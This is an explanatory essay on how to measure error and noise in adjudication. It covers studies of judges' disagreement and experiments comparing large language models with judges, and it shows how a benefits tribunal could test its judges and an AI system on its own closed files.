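Two judges seldom decide the same real case, but their decisions can still be compared if a court assigns cases at random, because each judge should then receive a similar mix of strong and weak ones. Large differences in how often judges grant claims must then come mostly from the judges. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag concluded in *Refugee Roulette* that the result of an American asylum case apparently depends largely on which official decides it. According to Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, the study looked for such differences at several levels, including asylum office interviews, immigration courts and the Board of Immigration Appeals.

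More recent figures come from TRAC, a research project that publishes each US immigration judge's record. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) covered six years of decisions. In San Francisco, which had 50 judges with enough cases to compare, one judge denied 1.3% of claims and another denied 91.6%. The gap was still above 90 percentage points when TRAC updated the figures to August 2025. These gaps are between the most extreme judges in a large court, and cases are not always assigned at random because some judges handle specialised ones. An earlier TRAC report, *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, gave a more typical gap of 56 points, where an applicant might have a 15% chance of success before one judge and a 71% chance before another in the same court.

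A gap like this sets a lower bound on error. If those two judges decided the same 100 claims, they would disagree on at least 56. If each claim has one right answer, they would make at least 56 mistakes in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 28%. We can't tell from the figures which judge made the mistakes. If both answers to a claim were defensible, their disagreement on it would be noise, not error.

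The real error rate could be much higher, because judges can also make the same mistakes. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) found that judges denied 94% of asylum claims in June 2026. During fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges lost their jobs or resigned, but three quarters of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–2026 also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. Unless the claims or the law changed just as much, many decisions in one period or the other were wrong.

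Two judges can also grant the same share of claims but choose different people. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) measures this in Canada's Federal Court, which hears challenges from people denied refugee status by the immigration authorities. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the person has an arguable case. If so, the case goes to a hearing, usually before a different judge. The court assigns both judges more or less at random. If Judges A and B each let through 14 of 100 cases, but eight of A's succeed at the hearing and only five of B's do, then A is better at recognising strong cases.

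Norris estimated that two first-stage judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2% of cases. A colleague with a similar approval rate would reject 58% of the cases that an average judge approved. Across all pairs of judges, including strict ones paired with lenient ones, the estimated disagreement was 23.1%, which implies an average error rate of at least 11.5%. Comparing approval rates alone would have revealed disagreement on only 8% of cases. The 13.2% estimate assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Without that assumption, judges with the same approval rate would disagree on at least 3.6% of cases.

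Norris also found that judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and that heavy workloads made newer judges less consistent. If the least consistent half of the judges became as consistent as the median judge, disagreement between judges with equal approval rates would fall from 13.2% to 8%.

Where officials do not receive cases at random, researchers have to adjust for differences between the cases. The Canadian law professor Sean Rehaag did this for the officials who make the first decision on refugee claims. One official granted 19% of claims in 2017 and another granted 97%, and large differences remained after adjusting for country of origin and other factors, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. Refugee decisions may be unusually inconsistent, though. Norris cites figures for criminal courts in Cook County, Illinois, where the conviction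 or incarceration rates of most judges differed by only about eight percentage points.

### The Israeli parole study and other irrelevant influences

Some researchers look for influences that should have no effect on a decision. In the best-known example, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. They suggested that tired judges fall back on refusing because it is the easiest answer. If prisoners had come before the judges in random order, this would mean that many stayed in prison because of the time of day.

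Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order was not random. The parole boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last, though those prisoners tend to lose at any hour. Norris had a similar concern about the Canadian court, where judges may put off their hardest decisions until later in the week. Norris therefore relied on when the parties had finished sending in their papers, rather than when each first-stage decision was made.

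Other critics thought the effect was too large to believe, because a fall from 65% to almost zero would mean that the facts of a prisoner's case hardly mattered just before lunch. Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that scheduling could explain part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will refuse more often then, even without being tired or hungry. Fatigue may still affect judges, but the parole study is a poor basis for estimating how many decisions it changes.

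Norris cites evidence of other irrelevant influences. In one study, American asylum judges were less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one. Another study linked judges' decisions to the result of the previous night's football game. Such studies can prove that an influence exists, but each covers only one cause of error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that a risk-scoring tool uses only recorded facts such as age and criminal history. This excludes irrelevant influences such as lunch, but it also excludes a defendant's remorse, which a judge may notice and which may be relevant.

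### Reversal rates in Canadian refugee cases and American death sentences

Courts often publish the share of appealed decisions that they reverse, but in Canada's Federal Court this share is probably too low to use as an error rate. Between 1995 and 2012, first-stage judges let through 14% of refugee cases and second-stage judges accepted 44% of those, so about 6% succeeded. Norris estimated that 19.4% would have succeeded if every case had received a full hearing, or about 11,400 cases instead of 3,700. Even the higher figure would miss some mistakes, because the judges ask only whether the refusal was reasonable, not whether it was right. Rehaag (2013), in *Thursday Thinkpiece*, studied more than 23,000 cases in the same court and called the first stage an arbitrary limit on refugees' access to justice.

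For American death sentences, the reversal rate is far higher than the rate of wrongful conviction. Gross and colleagues noted that if the pattern for sentences from 1973 to 1995 continues, courts will overturn the judgment against more than two thirds of prisoners sentenced to death. Most of these prisoners are probably guilty, and most will stay in prison for life. A court may reverse because the defendant's lawyer was incompetent, which is a procedural error even if the defendant committed the crime. Ordinary criminal appeals in the United States also mostly concern procedure and rarely lead to exoneration, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*.

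Reversal rates are also a poor way to compare judges. Hausman found in *The failure of immigration appeals* that some US immigration judges were up to three times more likely than colleagues in the same court to order deportation. Yet the Board of Immigration Appeals was no more likely to reverse the harsher judges' orders, so comparing reversal rates would not have revealed the difference.

### What each method can measure

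| Method | What it can tell you | What it can't tell you |
|---|---|---|
| Exonerations | A minimum rate of wrongful conviction, where people keep re-examining cases for decades | Wrongful acquittals, or the error rate in ordinary cases |
| Two deciders in the same case | A minimum average error rate, and an estimate of the actual rate if their mistakes are independent | How often both were wrong for the same reason |
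| Random assignment | How much the result depends on the judge, and a minimum average error rate | Which judge is right, or how often all of them are wrong |
| Irrelevant influences | Whether one particular factor changes decisions | The total error rate |
| Reversal rates | How often appeals succeed under the reviewer's rules | How many unappealed decisions were wrong, or how many wrong ones the reviewer left in place |
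| Blind re-decision of a random sample | The error rate by a stated yardstick, in both directions, and the amount of noise | Mistakes that all the reviewers share |

### Building a baseline for one tribunal

In blind re-decision, several judges separately decide the same cases without knowing the original result. In a similar study in 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American judges identical cases to sentence. The sentences varied widely, and Norris notes that a few consistently harsh or lenient judges accounted for little of the variation. Those cases were hypothetical, as was the one in Klerman and Spamann's later experiment on federal judges. A tribunal can use its own case files instead, which makes the results more relevant to its work.

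A tribunal that measures its error rate by having reviewers re-decide cases should choose closed ones, so that it doesn't interfere with a judge who is still making up their mind. An Ontario court ruled in 2019 that one tribunal's system of peer review for draft decisions was unlawful, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Consistency in Administrative Adjudication*. Before reviewing closed cases, a tribunal should decide how it will reopen a case if the reviewers find that it wrongly refused somebody.

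Suppose a benefits tribunal made 8,000 refusals and 2,000 grants last year. It draws 200 of each at random, including cases that nobody contested. Staff remove the result, the original judge's name, any appeal history and any AI output. Three judges, all following the higher courts' reading of the law, then decide each case and record how strong they thought the evidence was, as Spencer recommends. If the original judge heard witnesses, the reviewers need a recording. Without it, they may disagree with the original judge only because they saw less.

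If all three reviewers reach the opposite result from the original judge, the tribunal counts the original decision as wrong. If the reviewers split, they compare reasons to see whether somebody overlooked something or whether both answers are defensible. The tribunal should record their votes before this discussion, because those votes show how much reviewers differ on the same case.

If 30 of the 200 sampled refusals and 10 of the 200 sampled grants turn out to be wrong, the error rates are 15% for refusals and 5% for grants. The tribunal refuses four times as many people as it pays, so the overall error rate is (0.8 × 15%) + (0.2 × 5%), or 13%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Dividing 40 errors by 400 cases would give 10%, which is too low because refusals make up only half the sample. If the estimate is too imprecise, the tribunal needs a larger sample.

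A few months later, the tribunal can mix some of the same files into the reviewers' work again. If a judge gives a different answer the second time, the judge probably misread something or found the case close. If the judges repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, they probably interpret the rules differently. Clearer guidance can help when judges interpret the rules differently, while judges who read carelessly need more time or fewer cases. Norris's results suggest that misreading was the larger problem in the Canadian court.

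An AI system can then decide the same 400 cases, and the tribunal can score it the same way as the original judges, counting wrong refusals and wrong grants separately. The tribunal should measure the judges' errors before it introduces AI, because once judges are used to working from an AI system's drafts, it will be hard to find out how they would have decided without them.

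## Measuring how often AI is wrong on the same cases

Researchers have rarely given judges and AI the same case to decide. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have done so twice. Each time, they took a case that other scholars had used in an experiment on American federal judges and gave it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### A car accident between Kansas and Nebraska

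Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented case. Beatrice Parker was badly hurt as a passenger in a friend's car and sued the friend. A court had already valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000. The judges only had to choose which state's law applied.

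The experimenters varied three features of the case, each with two options, which made eight versions. The first was whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. A Wyoming court follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Either way, the two courts should reach opposite answers. The third, which should make no difference, was which of the two people deserved more sympathy. For example, one might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

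In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each version to GPT-5 25 times, for a total of 200 runs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

| Court and accident | Law the experimenters expected | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming court, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming court, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
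| South Dakota court, accident in Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota court, accident in Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| Total | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The judges' 52% is low partly because 48 of the 61 judges received a South Dakota version, on which they did worse. Weighting all eight versions equally raises their figure to about 61%. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic party.

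GPT-5 might have done well because its training data included the original study. When Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, it could not identify the source and sometimes confidently named the wrong scholar. They also ran the experiment on seven other models, all released in 2025 except GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

| Decider | Share of decisions that applied the expected law |
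|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5's 200 runs are repeated answers to eight versions of one dispute, and Posner and Saran compare them to asking the same person many times. The runs show that GPT-5 handles this dispute reliably. An agency should not read the score as a general error rate of zero, because measuring that rate would require testing GPT-5 on other disputes.

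### How many of the judges were wrong

Posner and Saran doubt that every judge who departed from the expected answer made a mistake. The South Dakota standard requires a court to consider several connections, including where the injury happened, and Posner and Saran think it allows a court to depart from the law of the shared home state for various reasons. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the couple had rented the car in Kansas and that Parker had spent a long time in hospital there. Klerman and Spamann had argued that South Dakota's courts had in practice made it a rule to apply the law of the shared home state.

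The disagreement matters because 26 of the judges' 29 departures came under the South Dakota standard. Fourteen of those 26 judges did make a plain mistake. They wrote that the two people lived in different states, because the driver had moved after the accident, but the test depends on where they lived when it happened. If only these 14 and the three departures in Wyoming count as errors, 28% of the judges were wrong. If every departure counts, 48% were. GPT-5 did better by either measure, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which departures count as errors.

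The judges may also have disliked the cap. They applied the expected law in 23 of 33 cases where it gave Parker full compensation, but in only 9 of 28 where it cut her award by two thirds. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap said they were making a public policy exception. Posner and Saran consider reluctance to apply the cap a plausible explanation, although the numbers are too small to establish it. A judge who departs from the law to compensate an injured woman has made an error by the written rule, but people who think judges should soften harsh rules may not consider it one.

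### An appeal in a war-crimes case

In the earlier experiment, first reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal modelled on a real case at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received an earlier appeal decision that required this proof, and half received one that did not. Each judge's defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who ridiculed the tribunal.

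The defendant's character had a detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the precedent did not. Judges upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45%. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, so a reviewer who read only those reasons would not have discovered its influence.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did.

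This experiment doesn't measure an error rate, because the precedent was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. However, three of the 31 judges clearly erred by giving reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. GPT-4o never did this, but three is a small number, and the judges had only an hour.

In the versions of the case where precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three quarters of the convictions, a weakness that matters for anyone who plans to use AI to review appeals. Posner and Saran suspected it had learned from its training data that most appeals fail. It disagreed with the trial court much more often in those versions when they asked it to assess the ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

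They also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version, although real judges' votes had varied widely. This is a problem for Hasday's proposed AI judge, which would follow the predicted majority, at least with a model of that generation.

GPT-4o could not process the whole trial judgment, so Posner and Saran gave it a summary. Some newer models were given the full text, and two of them, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, showed some leniency towards the sympathetic defendant, though GPT-4.1 did so at only one of two settings. The summaries may have left out details that would have made GPT-4o more lenient too.

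In the original results and most of the repeats with other models, the AI decided more like a group of law students than like the judges. Posner and Saran argue that the AI was therefore probably the worse judge, since hardly anyone thinks students would make better judges than professionals. But students could be better at applying a precedent to settled facts and still be worse at most of a judge's other work. An agency that wants officials to apply its rules as written may prefer an AI that decides like a student.

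### Following the rules or being fair

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested a wider range of situations. They collected about 50,000 decisions on six invented scenarios in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result. The decisions came from laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

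People balanced the rule against the circumstances, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and models told to do justice disregarded the rule. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir told them to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what judges would do, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

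For late applications like Ruth's, a model with strict instructions might refuse a claimant who was in hospital, while one with generous instructions might excuse people who simply forgot. Whoever writes the instructions could in effect decide every late application, which no single official can do. An agency should therefore test discretionary decisions separately and treat a change to the instructions as a change of policy.

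### Sentences close to the judges' average

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The benchmark was the judges' average sentence. The models' sentences were both less varied and closer to that average than the judges' own sentences. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

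Closeness to the average is a weak test of accuracy. Suppose five judges would impose sentences of two, three, four, five and six years. Their average is four years, and the judges differ from it by 1.2 years on average. An AI system that answers "three and a half years" without reading the file is half a year away, so it scores better than the typical judge.

The study calls the average a conservative benchmark and argues that a model which beats it must be closer to any plausible right answer. This is true of a model that matches the average exactly, but it can fail for one that only comes close. If the right sentence is six years, the five judges are wrong by two years on average, and a model that always gives four years is wrong by the same amount. A model that always gives three and a half years is wrong by two and a half, which is worse than the typical judge, and it is too lenient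 every time. The study did measure noise well, and the models had less of it than the judges. With only two cases, it could not show whether the models distinguish serious offences from less serious ones as well as judges do.

### Bail and the defendants who stayed in jail

Studies of bail mostly test risk-scoring tools, not language models. These tools are useful but far from perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure. If you pick one defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend and one who did not, a tool that scores 0.7 ranks the first as riskier 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

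Researchers who compare an algorithm with judges have to deal with missing outcomes. Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would have released ten of those 30. Nobody knows how the ten would have behaved if released. Released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide, because the judge may have jailed the ten for something the records leave out, such as a threat made in court.

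Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York bail decisions relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges. If a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 85 of a similar 100, the 15 extra releases indicate how some of the people the strict judge jailed would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved. Besides the possible cut in jailing, they estimated that their algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. They measured crime mainly as missed court dates.

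The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient towards risky defendants facing a minor charge and too harsh on lower-risk defendants facing a serious charge. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

Other comparisons favour AI less clearly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm's decisions in place of the judges' where they made those mistakes improved results, but the benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on how one weighs jail against crime. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment,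 a widely used risk tool, misclassified more defendants than judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. A good algorithm can therefore beat the average judge at predicting risk, but an agency can't assume that the one it has bought will.

A better prediction is also not always a better legal decision. Posner and Saran point out in *Judge AI* that New York law required judges to consider only flight risk, but many also considered public safety. An algorithm may outperform these judges partly because it assesses only flight risk.

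### Different answers to the same question

GPT-5 was perfectly consistent in the accident case, but three models from 2024 were not when Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested them on a series of legal disputes. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win each dispute. Posner and Saran report that the models often gave different answers to the same question, some on up to half the questions, even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

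The difficulty of the cases explains part of the difference. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took all their disputes from US appeals on which the judges had split. A model can give the same answer every time to a clear question but answer a disputed one almost at random. Two claimants with identical files could then get opposite results from the same system.

An advocate's skill can also sway an AI judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals with split decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four AI advocates of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI set-ups acted as judge. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so a judge that looked only at the merits would have let each win about half the time. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time,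 depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the weakest, it won at least 63% of the time, and more than 90% with one model as judge. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, it won between about 65% and 80% of the time.

Good lawyers presumably sway human judges too, and a hearing requires a judge who can respond to argument. A low score is not necessarily good, because the model may just be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Still, the result is a warning for a benefits agency. If Ruth writes her own letter and a capable AI system writes the agency's side, the outcome may depend partly on who wrote better. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model occasionally reasoned in favour of one party and then named the other as the winner.

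*Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt and to counterarguments. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes experiments in which a doctoral student named Chen tested whether popular models could stand in for an "ordinary reader" of a legal text. Chen found the models less stable than many people assume.

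Some judges have used models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms. One American appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) reply that such a test does not make a ruling more objective. They argue that somebody still has to choose how to find the ordinary meaning, and that what a legal term should cover is partly a question of values, which nobody can legitimately settle by polling language use. Their objection would apply even to a model whose answers never varied.

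### Bias for or against a party

A model may ignore sympathy in one case but not in another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models from 2025, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, meaning that they judged a person more moral for having been wronged. Their halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence judgments of everything else, was slightly weaker than people's, and much weaker when that quality was a prestigious credential. The study found that the models improved modestly on human judgment overall, but that results varied too much between models and answers for courts to rely on them at present.

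In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied details such as the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors and needed more convincing to convict, but had the same psychological biases. An agency that measured only consistency would have missed those biases and thought the models an improvement on human jurors.

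### Real case files and conflicting testimony

Like most of these tests, Posner and Saran's used invented cases, because researchers can't vary one fact at a time in a real case and the model may have read the published decision during training. They add that published decisions are a poor sample of disputes, since most disputes end without one. They are now studying real cases in a separate project, *Artificial Appellate Courts*.

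Other researchers have tested how well AI predicts the outcomes of real cases. A 2022 study by Elias Menezes-Neto and Marco Clementino, which Posner and Saran cite in *Judge AI*, found that language models predicted the results of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did. This kind of test counts a prediction as correct if it matches the court's decision, even when the court was wrong.

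The biggest gap in the evidence is how often AI is wrong when the facts are disputed. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments gave the AI facts that were already settled, either in the first judge's findings or in a statement both sides had agreed to. GPT-5's perfect score therefore measures how well it applied the law to known facts. But Ruth's case depended on whether she could sit through a working day, and her doctor's remark and her own account supported different answers.

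*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) comes a little closer to this problem by giving simulated AI jurors controversial criminal cases with emotional statements by the defendant. The jurors tended to stick to their early impressions, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. But the study reduced testimony and cross-examination to a speech by the defendant, so it did not test whether AI can work out which of two witnesses to believe. Until somebody tests this, the American Arbitration Association's decision to limit its AI arbitrator to disputes decided on documents looks sensible.

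### A test on the tribunal's own files

The tribunal that measured its judges' errors on 400 closed cases can test an AI system on the same files. It should first decide exactly which model, instructions and documents it will test. The model should receive the whole file, because a summary can omit details that would affect its decision in real use.

The cases must be new to the model. Closed benefit files work well because tribunals publish few of them, but the tribunal must also keep them from the vendor until the test is over. As a check, staff can give the model the opening of a document and ask it to continue, as Posner and Saran did with a court ruling. If the model reproduces the rest, the document was probably in its training data.

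The model should then decide each file several times. Suppose it decides all 400 files ten times each. It is right every time on 358 files, wrong every time on 26, and wrong five times out of ten on each of the other 16. That makes 340 wrong decisions out of 4,000, or 8.5%, before the tribunal adjusts for its mix of refusals and grants. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Treating the runs as 4,000 separate cases would give a margin of 0.9 percentage points, which is too small because there are only 400 cases.

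Running a case several times can reveal a mistake only if the AI's answer changes between runs. If the tribunal did this for every new case and sent those with differing answers to a person, it would catch most cases like the 16 but none like the 26.

Next, staff should reword and reorder the material given to the model without changing its meaning. They can move the agency's argument after the claimant's, turn a claimant's plain letter into one that a lawyer might write, and rephrase the instructions. Some answers will change because the model is unstable, so staff should also run the unchanged files again for comparison. If 3% of answers change when the files are identical and 10% change when the letter is better written, the quality of the writing is probably affecting results.

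Staff should also swap traits that should not affect the decision, such as the claimant's sex or nationality. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which built a fairness test from real judicial documents, separates three problems that such swaps can reveal. A model may change its answers in no particular direction, be biased against one group, or be less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, a model that changes 12 decisions when a man's name is replaced with a woman's is inconsistent if six changes go in each direction, and biased if 11 go against the woman.

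A system that refused everybody would pass the rewording and swapping tests. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, lists sensitivity among five things to measure, along with accuracy, consistency, bias and persuasiveness. One way to test sensitivity is to change a fact that should matter. If a new medical report says Ruth can sit for seven hours instead of one, the decision should usually change too.

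Finally, the tribunal should break down the results by type of case and compare them with its judges' results. In this example the judges made 40 mistakes and the AI made the equivalent of 34:

| Type of case | Judges' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 routine files | 24 (8%) | 6 (2%) |
| 100 files with conflicting medical evidence | 16 (16%) | 28 (28%) |
| All 400 files | 40 (10%) | 34 (8.5%) |

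The AI decides better than people overall but worse when the evidence conflicts. The tribunal could let it decide routine files and leave those with conflicting evidence to people, provided that staff can tell which are which before anyone decides the case. The tribunal should also compare the AI with people separately on questions of law, fact and discretion.

The tribunal has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. GPT-4o scored 90% in the accident case. GPT-4.1, which the same company released almost a year later, scored 50% because it applied South Dakota's legal test even in Wyoming.

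## Finding mistakes that repeat across cases

Two adjudicators can each get 5% of cases wrong but pose very different risks. One may make unrelated mistakes that could happen to anybody, while the other may make a shared error, a mistake with one cause that recurs in every case with the same feature. A shared error does more harm until someone notices it, but is then easier to repair.

### The same 5,000 mistakes in two agencies

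Suppose two agencies each decide 100,000 disability claims a year and refuse 40,000 of them. At each agency, 5,000 of the refusals are wrong and all the grants are right. One agency has 500 human judges, who each decide 200 claims and wrongly refuse ten people on average. They misread a report, overlook a letter or rush a file, so anyone entitled to the benefit could be wrongly refused.

The AI agency uses a single system, which makes only one kind of mistake. If a doctor writes that a patient has good days, the system treats this as proof that the patient can work. It therefore wrongly refuses all 5,000 claimants whose illness comes and goes, because they can't keep a job if they can work only on good days. It decides every other claim correctly.

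If each agency wrongly refuses Daniel, who has multiple sclerosis, he can apply again with the same evidence. In the human agency, a different judge will probably decide his claim. That agency wrongly refused 5,000 of its 65,000 entitled claimants, so the chance of a second mistake is about 7.7%. The AI agency will refuse him again, however often he applies. Something like this apparently happened to Kyle Behm, a job applicant whose story *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) takes from a book by Cathy O'Neil. One employer after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition.

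Daniel's 7.7% risk in the human agency assumes that every valid claim is equally easy to get wrong. Suppose instead that all the judges' mistakes come from 10,000 valid claims that are hard to judge, and that a judge has an even chance of getting each of these wrong. The error rate is still 5%, but someone with a wrong refusal now has a 50% chance of getting another. In general, let p be the chance that an adjudicator gets a particular claim wrong. If everyone with a wrong refusal reapplies, the share who receive a second one is

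(average of p²) ÷ (average of p)

| How the mistakes fall | Wrong refusals at first | Still wrongly refused after everyone reapplies |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all valid claims | 5,000 | About 385 |
| On 10,000 hard claims, each with an even chance | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| On every claim with one feature | 5,000 | 5,000 |

An agency can estimate this share by taking cases it knows were decided wrongly and either mixing them with other files for different judges to decide or running them through the AI system again.

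Now suppose that one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, and that the appeal court corrects every mistake it sees. At each agency, the court helps 500 people and leaves 4,500 without their benefit. The human agency's mistakes have little in common, so a ruling on one claim helps hardly anyone else. The ruling may not prevent the next mistake either. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that the Appeals Council of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which reviews disability judges' decisions, sent faulty decisions back for years, and the most common reasons stayed much the same.

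In the AI agency, one ruling that good days do not prove fitness for work could help all 5,000 people, but the court has to notice that their cases share the same mistake. If 50 appeal judges divide the work, each will see the mistake about ten times a year, scattered among other appeals, and may treat it as a one-off each time. Even a clear ruling will help only the person who appealed until someone changes the software and looks for the other people affected.

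An auditor who re-decides 400 random claims from each agency will find about 20 mistakes in each, the same error rate. To see the difference, the auditor has to check what the 20 claimants have in common. In the AI agency all 20 will have an illness that comes and goes, while in the human agency probably only one or two will, because one in 13 entitled claimants has such an illness. Even three mistakes, all involving such an illness, would be a strong hint of a pattern, because the chance of that would be 1/13 × 1/13 × 1/13, or about 1 in 2,200, if mistakes fell at random among entitled claimants.

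Once the auditor finds the fault, the AI agency can search its records for illnesses of this kind and have people re-decide 5,000 claims, which takes 2,500 hours at half an hour each. The human agency has nothing to search for, so it would have to reread all 40,000 refusals to find its remaining mistakes. That would take 20,000 hours, and the reviewers would make some mistakes of their own. The AI agency loses much of this advantage if its records don't list each claimant's diagnosis in a searchable form.

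Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger of using one algorithm everywhere. They point out that if 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. That argument doesn't apply to a benefit with no limit on the number of recipients. If a second judge grants Daniel's claim, nobody else loses a place, so using different adjudicators can reduce the number of people left without the benefit. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes depend directly on it. This argument does apply to benefits, and the auditor's 20 cases are an example.

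### GPT-4.1 and the judges in the accident case

GPT-4.1's mistakes in the Kansas and Nebraska accident case were almost as concentrated as the invented AI agency's. Its overall score was close to the judges', but the scores for the two courts were far apart.

| Decider | Applied the expected law in Wyoming | Applied the expected law in South Dakota | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 52% |
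| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4.1 has a "common domicile bias": it prefers the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own doctrine requires. A litigant in South Dakota would have been much better off with GPT-4.1 than with the judges, but one in Wyoming would have got the wrong law from it every time. This difference isn't visible in the overall scores, which are about the same for GPT-4.1 and the judges.

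The fault would also be unusually easy to correct. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who knew the pattern could have reversed GPT-4.1's answer in every Wyoming case and raised its score to 100%. A court should not rely on reversing answers, but it could send Wyoming cases to someone else until it had a better model. No change this simple would have corrected the judges or Llama 4 Scout, which also scored 50% but showed no clear difference between the two courts. Llama's answers tended to avoid the cap on damages.

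The judges' mistakes also followed a pattern, since the judges too seem to have avoided the cap. They applied it less often than the expected law required, by 8 percentage points under Wyoming's firm rule and by 17 under South Dakota's looser standard, which gave more discretion to a judge reluctant to apply the cap.

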